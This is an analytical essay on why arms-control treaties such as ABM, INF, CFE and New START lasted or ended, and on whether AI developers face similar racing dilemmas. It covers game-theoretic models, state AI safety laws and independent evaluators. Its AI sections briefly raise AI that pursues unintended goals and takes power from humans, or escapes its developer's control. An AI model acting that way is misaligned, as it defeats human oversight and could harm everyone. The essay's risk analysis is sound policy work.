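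The right to withdraw also makes compliance figures look better. As Chayes and Chayes point out, a state that gives notice and leaves has not violated the treaty, even if it starts building the forbidden weapons the next day. A treaty's members can therefore have a perfect compliance record until the treaty ends.

*The Irreversibility Paradox* concludes from six agreements that the more flexible ones tend to last longer. The argument is sensible, but the cases don't establish it. Nearly all arms control treaties have withdrawal clauses, so the clauses can't explain why some treaties survive and others don't. Only one of the six, the Biological Weapons Convention, was still in force and working relatively well in 2023. It survived a huge Soviet violation partly because the United States had little interest in resuming its own offensive program.

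Physical steps can make a promise harder to reverse even if the law allows a state to leave the treaty. The United States and Russia agreed to dispose of 34 tons of plutonium each, partly by turning it into reactor fuel. When the United States decided to dilute and bury its share instead, Russia objected that someone could dig the plutonium up again, and later suspended the agreement.

Four nuclear powers have stopped producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, although no treaty requires them to. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, attributes this kind of restraint to these states not needing more material. If he is right, a treaty would have changed little so far, although it could make it harder for them to resume production quietly in the future.

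## Which arms-control treaties lasted, and why did others end?

Between 2002 and 2026, the United States and Russia withdrew from or let expire every treaty that limited the forces they aim at each other. The worldwide bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests in the atmosphere are still in force, even though several governments have made or used the banned weapons.

| Treaty | In force | What it covers | How members check | Status in December 2026 |
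|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 1963– | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Their own sensors | In force |
| ABM | 1972–2002 | Missile defenses | Satellites | Ended; US withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975– | Biological weapons | No inspections | In force |
| INF | 1988–2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, satellites | Ended; US withdrew |
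| Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) | 1992– | Tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, combat aircraft, attack helicopters | Inspections, exchanges of data | Russia left in 2023; NATO members suspended it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997– | Chemical weapons | Inspections by an international body | In force |
| Open Skies | 2002– | Unarmed observation flights | The flights themselves | In force without the US and Russia |
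| New START | 2011–2026 | Long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections until 2020, data until 2023 | Expired |

### Leaving the ABM and INF treaties

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 to limit missile defenses, Washington worried only about Soviet and, to a lesser extent, Chinese long-range missiles. Missile technology then spread. North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, and a year later Congress made it national policy to build a defense against limited missile attacks as soon as the technology allowed. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later.

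The Bush administration said the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had to end because technology had changed. But many American conservatives had wanted missile defenses since the 1980s, and Russia in 2001 was too poor to impose serious consequences on the United States for leaving. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, but he signed a new treaty on warhead cuts with Bush before the withdrawal took effect. In 2018, however, Putin presented several nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defenses and said they were a response to the American withdrawal.

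The INF Treaty worked well for about two decades. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended ten years later. Russia then developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-distance tests from fixed launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and each set of tests looked legal on its own.

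The Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 and spent the next few years trying to bring it back into compliance. The Trump administration withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. The United States had lacked a credible response to the violation. It had no comparable missile ready to deploy, and its European allies were not eager to host one, so Russia lost little by continuing.

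China's missiles gave the United States another reason to leave. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

### Leaving CFE and Open Skies

The CFE treaty gave NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact equal limits, including 20,000 tanks each, between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons by 1995. But the Warsaw Pact had dissolved in 1991, and the Soviet allies still in it at the end had all joined NATO by 2004.

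If two alliances have 20,000 tanks each, and countries holding a quarter of one side's tanks join the other, the balance becomes 25,000 to 15,000, even though nobody has built a tank or broken a rule. Parity failed in roughly this way, and full compliance could not have prevented this.

In 1999, negotiators tried to repair the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe by replacing its limits on alliances with limits on individual countries. NATO members refused to ratify the new version until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in November 2023.

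The Open Skies Treaty let members fly over one another's territory with cameras, but it did not limit weapons. Members made more than 1,500 such flights. Russia annoyed the other members by restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia, but most of them wanted to keep the treaty. The United States had satellites that could photograph more than the aircraft could, but many of its allies had no such satellites.

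The Open Skies Treaty lost domestic support in the United States. Conservative senators called for withdrawal in 2019, arguing that Russia was cheating and that the flights added little to what satellites already showed. Trump gave formal notice in May 2020 without accusing Russia of a material breach, a violation serious enough to be legal grounds for ending the treaty. Leading Democrats thought the treaty was worth keeping despite its problems. Russia left a year after the United States did, because the remaining members would not promise to keep their photographs from the Americans.

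### New START and what came after it

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but said it would still respect the limits. The United States then stopped sharing most of its own data. American officials could no longer confirm that Russia was below 1,550 warheads, and thought it might have gone slightly over in 2024.

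New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's limits informally for a year after they expired. Trump initially called this a good idea, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States had not formally replied by the day before the treaty ended.

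On February 5, 2026, the day New START expired, Trump rejected Putin's offer to extend its deployment limits for one year and said that experts should work on a new and better treaty, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026). He also called New START a badly negotiated deal that was "being grossly violated". The Diplomatic Insight's *Trump Rejects Putin's Proposal to Extend New START* interprets this as a reference to the suspended inspections.

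The larger obstacle was China. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that real arms control is impossible without China because its nuclear force is growing so fast. The number of parties was therefore the condition that failed, since two states could no longer settle the matter between themselves.

A third nuclear power makes it harder to agree on limits. Let U, R and C be the numbers of American, Russian and Chinese warheads. Suppose the United States wants at least as many as both rivals together (U ≥ R + C), while Russia wants at least as many as the United States (R ≥ U). Both can be satisfied only if C is zero, so if China has any warheads, the United States or Russia has to accept less than it wants.

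No binding agreement has replaced New START. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on February 11 that Russia would respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month understanding, and a Russian spokesman confirmed the talks, but American officials did not. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, for the first time since the 1970s the two countries have no arms control treaty, no tacit understanding and no negotiations under way.

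On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps toward limits. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) gives the announcement little weight because those three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 that has produced no tangible results on arms control.

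Xi's statement in November did not repeat China's long-standing insistence that it will not negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. That would be a large concession for him, but the question at least sounds like the start of a negotiation.

Several *confidence-building measures*, steps such as hotlines and notifications that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons, have outlasted the treaties. The United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches, and both run risk reduction centers around the clock. On September 11, 2001, the United States used its center to assure Russia that the alert of American forces was not aimed at Russia. China has a launch-notification agreement with Russia but none with the United States.

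The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with a three-way notification agreement and perhaps moving later to a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. China might accept that cap because it is unlikely to reach 700 even with every launcher loaded. For the same reason, the cap would do little to limit the build-up that worries Washington.

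### Treaties that survived cheating

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is the oldest of the treaties that lasted. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but no country has done so since.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty lasted partly because it still allowed underground tests. The superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. This fits the warning by Downs and colleagues that good compliance often means an undemanding treaty. But the treaty did end the radioactive fallout from American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which was much of what the public had wanted.

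The Biological Weapons Convention required more of its members but secured less compliance. After signing it, the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the real cause and said so, but it stayed in the convention.

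The United States lost little by staying in the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had given up the American biological arsenal in 1969, before the convention existed. Anyone who attacked the country with biological weapons would have faced its nuclear forces either way, and keeping biological weapons of its own would have added very little to that threat.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a similar case, with far better verification. Its members declared about 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents and destroyed all of them under international inspection, with the United States finishing last in July 2023. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, gave up a declared stockpile, and then used chemical weapons again. In 2018 Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in the English town of Salisbury. The members responded by adding Novichoks to the list of controlled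 chemicals, and in 2021 they took away Syria's vote.

No member answered these violations by rebuilding its own chemical arsenal. In the repeated game, a cheated state arms in reply. But if state B has no use for the weapon, state A's cheating does not start an arms race, and the treaty survives. B has to punish A by other means, as Britain and its allies did when they expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats after the Salisbury poisoning. Such a treaty can last a long time and still do little to stop a state determined to cheat.

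The three surviving treaties therefore suggest that a treaty can outlast serious violations if its other members can tolerate the cheating. They are poor evidence that rivals can keep lasting limits on the weapons they rely on most.

### Comparing many cases at once

A few cases can support almost any theory, so some researchers use *qualitative comparative analysis* to compare larger sets of treaties. They record which of several conditions were present in each case and use logic to find which combinations accompany success or failure.

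One comparison of 24 American decisions to support, refuse or leave arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021 uses four conditions: whether the president was a Republican, whether conservative treaty skeptics were strong in the Senate, whether the treaty seemed to lack reciprocity, and whether the Cold War was over. A treaty counted as lacking reciprocity if it gave a rival better terms, left out other major powers, or had a member that both Democrats and Republicans thought was cheating.

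The United States supported a treaty in 15 cases and refused or left one in nine. Two combinations account for eight of the nine.

| Combination | Treaties the United States refused or left |
|---|---|
| Democratic president, treaty that lacked reciprocity | SALT II, the mine ban, the comprehensive nuclear test ban |
| Republican president, strong conservative skeptics in the Senate | INF, Open Skies, the Arms Trade Treaty, the cluster munitions ban, the ban on all nuclear weapons |

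The ninth case is the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The method cannot explain it, because the United States agreed to START in 1991 and Bush's 2002 warhead treaty under the same four conditions. Every treaty the United States supported was reciprocal except SALT I, which allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers.

The study's most useful evidence may be the INF Treaty. Obama and Trump faced the same Russian violation, and both governments said that Russia was cheating, but Obama stayed in the treaty and Trump left. Russia's missile deployments had advanced in the meantime, so the situations were not identical, but the change of president surely mattered.

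A similar comparison covers 22 agreements on conventional forces in Europe since the First World War. It rates 13 as full successes, four as failures and five as in between, judging mainly by how long they lasted and whether the parties went to war. The four conditions here are rivalry between great powers, limits on a country's total forces, a demilitarized area, and an outside body with real authority to carry out the agreement.

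Rival great powers did badly when they limited each other's total forces without a demilitarized area or an outside body. Of the four agreements of this kind, the London naval treaties and the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 score 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, INF scores 0.6 and CFE scores 0.4. Great powers did much better when they agreed to keep forces out of a particular place, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic or Spitsbergen in the Arctic. All four agreements of this second kind score 1.

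Spitsbergen's demilitarized status has lasted a century partly because few governments have thought the islands worth a fight. Great powers limit their total forces when they are seriously afraid of each other, so these agreements are less likely to last. Spitsbergen's record therefore doesn't show that Washington and Moscow should have demilitarized some islands instead. The study acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a small demilitarized area would do little for a rivalry that spans continents.

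Small samples make such patterns unreliable. In the European study, 13 of 22 agreements, or 59 percent, succeeded fully. If every agreement had that same chance of success regardless of its conditions, a combination of conditions found in three agreements would show a perfect record about 21 percent of the time (0.59³). Researchers who examine several combinations should therefore expect to find some perfect records by chance. The Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk agreements have the same four conditions, but the study counts two of them as successes and the third as a complete failure.

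The findings also depend heavily on judgments about individual cases. The American study classifies SALT II as lacking reciprocity, largely because of Soviet conduct, although the treaty set equal ceilings. If SALT II were classified as reciprocal, it would break the pattern for Democratic presidents. Both studies help rule out simple explanations, such as the idea that great powers can never keep an agreement, but neither can show how much any one condition matters.

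### When enemies decide to agree

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that when rivals sign an agreement after years of refusing to negotiate, the reason is often political upheaval in one of the countries. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or unrest makes the other side less sure of what it is dealing with, and this uncertainty can make an agreement worth trying.

The claim seems odd at first because political scientists usually treat uncertainty as a cause of war. Vaynman uses the word to mean how unsure a state is about whether its rival would keep a deal. A state that is 90 percent sure its rival would comply, or 90 percent sure it would cheat, is fairly certain, and uncertainty is greatest at 50 percent. A hostile state can therefore move toward the middle by becoming less predictable, without becoming friendly.

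An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead to an agreement. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to state A. If B cheats, A loses 8 with no monitoring, 5 if the two sides exchange reports, and nothing if inspectors catch B in time. Reports lower the deal's value to A by 0.4, and inspections lower it by 1.5, partly because they expose secrets. Having no deal is worth 0.

| A's estimate that B would comply | Informal restraint | Agreement with reports | Agreement with inspections | A's best choice |
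|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 | Informal restraint |
| 80 percent | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | Reports |
| 50 percent | −2.0 | −0.9 | 0.5 | Inspections |
| 10 percent | −6.8 | −4.5 | −1.1 | No deal |

If state A trusts its rival B but begins to have doubts, it moves from informal restraint to a written agreement with light monitoring, which Vaynman calls *hedging*. If A is convinced that B would cheat but becomes less sure, it moves from no deal to a deal with intrusive inspections, which Vaynman calls *risking*. Upheaval can therefore lead to an agreement whether A previously trusted or distrusted B, and that earlier view determines how intrusive the monitoring is.

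The INF Treaty is an example of risking. Reagan's advisers doubted Soviet intentions, and the Soviets had doubts of their own. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were writing memos about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped make the treaty possible.

Vaynman's argument explains well why a treaty between such suspicious governments had such intrusive inspections. It is harder to show that American uncertainty about Gorbachev's views led to the treaty, because he really was more willing to compromise than earlier Soviet leaders, and that alone could explain it. The best test would be to look at new leaders who turned out to be no more cooperative than their predecessors. If agreements also became more common after those leaders took office, Vaynman's explanation would have a clear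 advantage.

Political change can also end arms-control agreements that it helped create. If a state signs a treaty because its rival's new leader might be sincere, the treaty will look less attractive once the state has made up its mind about that leader, or once a different leader takes over. This argument extends Vaynman's theory, which is about how agreements are created, but it fits the American record after 2016 rather well.

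### The case against arms control

Skeptics of arms control can say they expected all five endings. The strategist Colin Gray argued in the early 1990s that arms control is paradoxical because the states that need it are those that might fight each other, and such states cannot agree on anything important. He also worried that democracies would disarm while aggressive states did not.

In 1961 Fred Iklé, who later ran the American arms control agency, asked what a democracy would do after it detected a violation. Voters may not want to pay for a new arms program, and officials may not want to admit that their treaty has failed. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty five years after accusing Russia of violating it, the kind of delay Iklé was worried about.

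A treaty can also limit how a state responds to rivals that never signed it. Michaela Dodge, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in 2015, concluded that the INF Treaty was no longer useful. Opponents of New START said it stopped the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter both Russia and China. New START also left out short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. Liang reports that Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, called this an "intolerable disadvantage" in February 2026.

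Gray's paradox contains a good deal of truth, since SALT I required little and the deep cuts came as the Cold War was ending. But the test ban followed one of the Cold War's worst crises, and the INF Treaty was signed before anyone knew the conflict was nearly over.

The worry that treaties trap democracies looks weaker, since the United States used withdrawal clauses to leave the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties. Its complaints about violations also sometimes got results. In 1989 the Soviets admitted that their radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty and agreed to tear it down, after the United States made clear it would not sign a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood.

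A treaty's end is also weak evidence that it was useless while it lasted. Under the INF Treaty, neither the United States nor Russia had any of the banned missiles in the field from 1991 until Russia began to deploy the 9M729 around 2017. The Soviet collapse might have led to the removal of many of these missiles even without the treaty. But Russia went to a lot of trouble to disguise its tests of the 9M729, which would have been pointless if the treaty had imposed no restraint at all.

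The skeptics have a stronger case for ending New START than for never having signed it. An American government that believes it must deter two large nuclear powers has reason to want more than 1,550 warheads. But ending the limits also frees Russia to expand. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators in February 2026 that if the Americans started to expand, Russia could load extra warheads onto its missiles faster than they could.

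### Which conditions matter most?

The grades below show how well the record supports each condition as a reason treaties last. "Strong" means that several cases support the condition and none clearly contradicts it, or that the condition changed during a treaty's life and the treaty's fortunes changed with it.

| Condition | Support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable parity | Strong | CFE failed after one alliance dissolved; Japan left the naval treaties once it rejected an inferior ratio; the United States has rarely backed a treaty that seemed unequal |
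| Domestic support | Strong for the United States, weak elsewhere | Obama and Trump reacted differently to the same INF violation; Biden extended New START within weeks of taking office |
| Credible response | Moderate | Pressure worked on the Krasnoyarsk radar and failed on the 9M729; the biological weapons ban survived with hardly any response |
| Checkable limits | Moderate | The test ban has lasted with easy checks; New START lost its inspections before it expired; but CFE had thorough inspections and still failed |
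| Stable technology | Weak | Only the ABM Treaty ended mainly over a change in technology, and its opponents had other motives |
| Few parties | Weak | The chemical weapons ban has more than 190 members, while the ABM and INF treaties had very few |

The low grade for few parties needs explaining, since China's absence did so much damage to INF and New START. The small membership of both treaties was the problem because a third state outside them had become too strong to ignore. Whether a treaty lasts seems to depend on whether it includes every state that could upset the balance, which means two members for some weapons and nearly every state for others.

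Being able to verify limits might matter more for whether treaties begin than for how long they last. In Coe and Vaynman's cases, rivals gave up on agreements that they could not safely verify. But once the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) was in force, inspectors' reports did little to help a Russian government whose former allies had joined NATO.

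## Do AI developers face the same problem?

The treaties discussed so far limited weapons that governments owned and mostly understood. But private companies build most advanced AI, and people disagree about what the winner of an AI race would gain. The theory supports different policies depending on who is right.

Much of the argument concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines this as AI that can pursue complex goals over long periods and do every kind of mental work at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far better than any human. Some people expect the first country to build either one to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else.

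### Three kinds of race

If such a lead would last forever, relative gains would be nearly all that mattered, and the payoffs would resemble the earlier table in which each state counts only its own payoff minus its rival's. A treaty that kept the two sides level would be worth little to the side that expected to win.

Ordinary commercial competition is very different, because a company with the second-best model can still sell it. It may also catch up cheaply through *distillation*, which means training its own system on the leader's outputs. A six-month lead is therefore worth roughly six months of extra sales, and an agreement to slow down would mostly hurt customers. There are also many competitors, which makes relative gains matter less, according to Snidal.

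In a third kind of race, the technology could ruin everyone, including the winner. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each side gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The catastrophe can be modelled as a loss of 100 for each side, with a 3 percent chance if one side races and a 3.5 percent chance if both do. Both sides' expected payoffs then fall by 3 in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

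| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −3 | −2.5, −2.5 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If B races, A still does slightly better by racing, because most of the danger exists whatever A does. Game theorists call this an *assurance* game, and it has the same structure as Rousseau's stag hunt. An agreement needs much less punishment to survive here than in a prisoner's dilemma, but it does need trust. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will too.

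Small changes in the risk can change which game the two sides are playing. If a lone racer created a risk of less than 2 percent, and a second racer still added half a percentage point, the two sides would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. If the second racer added more than 1 percentage point, A should hold back even if its rival raced.

Both sides also have to believe in the danger. If A puts the risk from a lone racer at 3 percent and B puts it at 1 percent, B will race whatever A does. A will then race too, even though it thinks the result is terrible for both.

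### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a similar prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then argue that two of these numbers are too high.

The value of mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 because a race would make several disasters more likely. AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend might take power from humans. Even if engineers prevented this, a small group could use obedient AI to seize control, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

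They also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring domination. The leader might need a large lead to dominate, and a rival could steal its model or sabotage its data centers first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in a narrow sense. In their revised table, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never leaves the state worse off, so it should race if it has any doubt about its rival. The game becomes one of assurance only if the lone racer's payoff falls below 3. Their own arguments support a lower payoff, since a lone racer could also lose control of its AI, but these tables include that extra danger only when both sides race.

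They do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue instead that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow. This argument, which is the security dilemma again, is a good reason not to treat the race as inevitable, but it does not help a government that has already concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its rival is racing.

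### If the winner could keep its lead

Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and on each side's ability to destroy the other. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that a race for a lasting AI monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. A leader that expected to win would even refuse monitoring, because it would warn the rival and weaken the leader's advantage. Daley thinks limited monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last.

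How much this matters depends on how confident the leader is and how much it fears the technology. Suppose the leader values a monopoly at 100, an agreement that keeps the two sides level at 50, and domination by its rival at 0. The table shows how large the risk of catastrophe must be before the leader prefers the agreement.

| Leader's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Risk needed if catastrophe is as bad as losing (0) | Risk needed if catastrophe is far worse (−100) |
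|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 17 percent | 6 percent |
| 80 percent | 38 percent | 17 percent |
| 95 percent | 47 percent | 23 percent |

Even a confident leader might therefore accept limits if it thought the risk of catastrophe was high enough. But that risk would have to be much higher if officials considered defeat just as bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might think this way. The paper compares this view to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggests that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

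A rival that saw a monopoly coming might also attack while it still could, as a weakening state does in the bargaining theorists' account of shifting power. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

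### What rivals know about each other

Institutionalists generally expect better information to help rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that better information can also make a race more dangerous.

In their model, two states compete to build a powerful technology, and each decides how much of its capability to sacrifice for safety. Full safety lowers a state's performance by one unit. The state that performs better is more likely to win, and the winner uses the technology. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that harms both states equally. A race is more *decisive* when a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning by more.

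In the model's extreme case, where the better performer always wins and both sides know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by *enmity*. Enmity measures how much a state loses if its rival succeeds instead, and it runs from just above 0 to 1.

| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.9 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 percent | 80 percent |
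| 0.3 | 67 percent | 40 percent |
| 0.5 | 44 percent | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The leader still wins in all of these cases. But if the laggard is close behind and cutting safety, the leader has to cut safety too to stay in front. A leader that is far enough ahead can be careful and still stay in front.

Learning about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close take more risks. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than secrecy unless the race was quite decisive, in which case it was more dangerous. States took the least risk when they did not even know their own capability, since they could not tell whether cutting corners would help.

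The result doesn't contradict the institutionalists, because the model includes no agreement to monitor. Knowing that a rival is keeping a promise is different from knowing that it is one step behind. But a scheme in which AI developers report their systems' capabilities but accept no limits on what they do next could make a close race worse.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing its own version of the technology. Both states then become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This model fits AI well, since the company in second place also runs powerful systems.

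The historical evidence is looser. In 1939–1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their work on fission. As the estimates narrowed and success looked more certain, the United States spent far more and worried less about safety. That matches the prediction for a race that becomes more decisive, but the United States had also entered the Second World War by then. Another example, the race to launch a satellite, carried little risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides.

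### The case for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China in AI, partly for safety. If it had a twelve-month lead when its AI became dangerous, it could spend six months making the AI safe and still be first. With a lead of only one month, it would have to choose between safety and staying ahead. He also expected a strong lead to help Washington negotiate international safety rules.

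Emery-Xu and colleagues' model supports part of this, since a leader that knows it is far ahead cuts fewer corners. They also cite an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a larger gap made the race safer between milder enemies but more dangerous between bitter ones. The case for a lead is therefore weakest in bitter rivalries, which are the kind that make people want one.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. It assumes that China would not attack before the United States won, and that an American government would use its lead to improve safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. Secrecy is another weak point. Toby Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project, found that Soviet spies got its key ideas despite very strict security. He concluded that an AI developer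 would have little time for last-minute safety work before rivals caught up.

Aschenbrenner's argument gives a leader a better reason to protect its existing advantage than to speed up. If two rivals both race to build a safety margin, they may end up level, leaving neither with a margin. A lead may also be useful for bargaining. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. This resembles the side payments that Grieco thought could make unequal deals acceptable.

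### Nuclear weapons as a guide

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same differences between the two technologies appear regularly in these works. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, while a bomb is a physical object with one main purpose. AI is also changing faster than international institutions usually can, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology early on.

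After Hiroshima, no government had to be persuaded that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but governments have no comparable agreement about the danger of AI. This may be the most important difference for the theory of cooperation, because the assurance game depends on both sides believing in the risk.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because we can learn from failures. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. This supports Daley's point about parity. If a country that leads in AI proposes a freeze that leaves it permanently ahead, it should expect rivals to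 reject it for a similar reason.

The review can't show how useful the analogy is overall. Hatz included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so researchers who thought the comparison was hopeless were less likely to appear.

### Companies have a government above them

The United States and China deal with each other under anarchy, but two companies in California share a government. If both companies would be safer going slower, that government can act as the outside enforcer that states A and B lacked, by ordering both to slow down and punishing either one that refuses.

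So far, American states have mostly used this power to demand information. California's SB 53, in force since 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI escaping its developer's control. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The largest must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

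A published safety plan is thus a promise that a court can enforce, which two rival states cannot give each other. But the company writes the plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 does not limit how capable a model can be or how quickly a company can build it. It also requires a company to report the theft of a model only if someone is hurt, so a foreign government could copy a company's best model without the company having to report it.

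New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same safety plans and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that developers get only 72 hours to report an incident, and that the largest must file a statement with the state before they develop or deploy a frontier model there. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

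Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The penalties are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face the main requirements. In the one-round game, a fine worked only if it was larger than the gain from cheating. Bad publicity may worry these companies more than the fine. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests the much stronger penalty of stopping companies that break the rules from accumulating the advanced chips they need.

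Some companies have gone further than the law requires. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

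These evaluators face a milder version of the transparency–security trade-off. Like arms inspectors, they see valuable secrets, but they are not rivals planning to use them in a war, and a company can sue if they break a confidentiality agreement. The Soviet Union could not sue American inspectors. Evaluators could also give competing companies the assurance they need to hold back, if their reports covered what each company was building as well as how safe it was. The arrangement is weak because it was voluntary. Both companies agreed to the terms, and a company with something to hide could have declined.

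### Agreements to slow down

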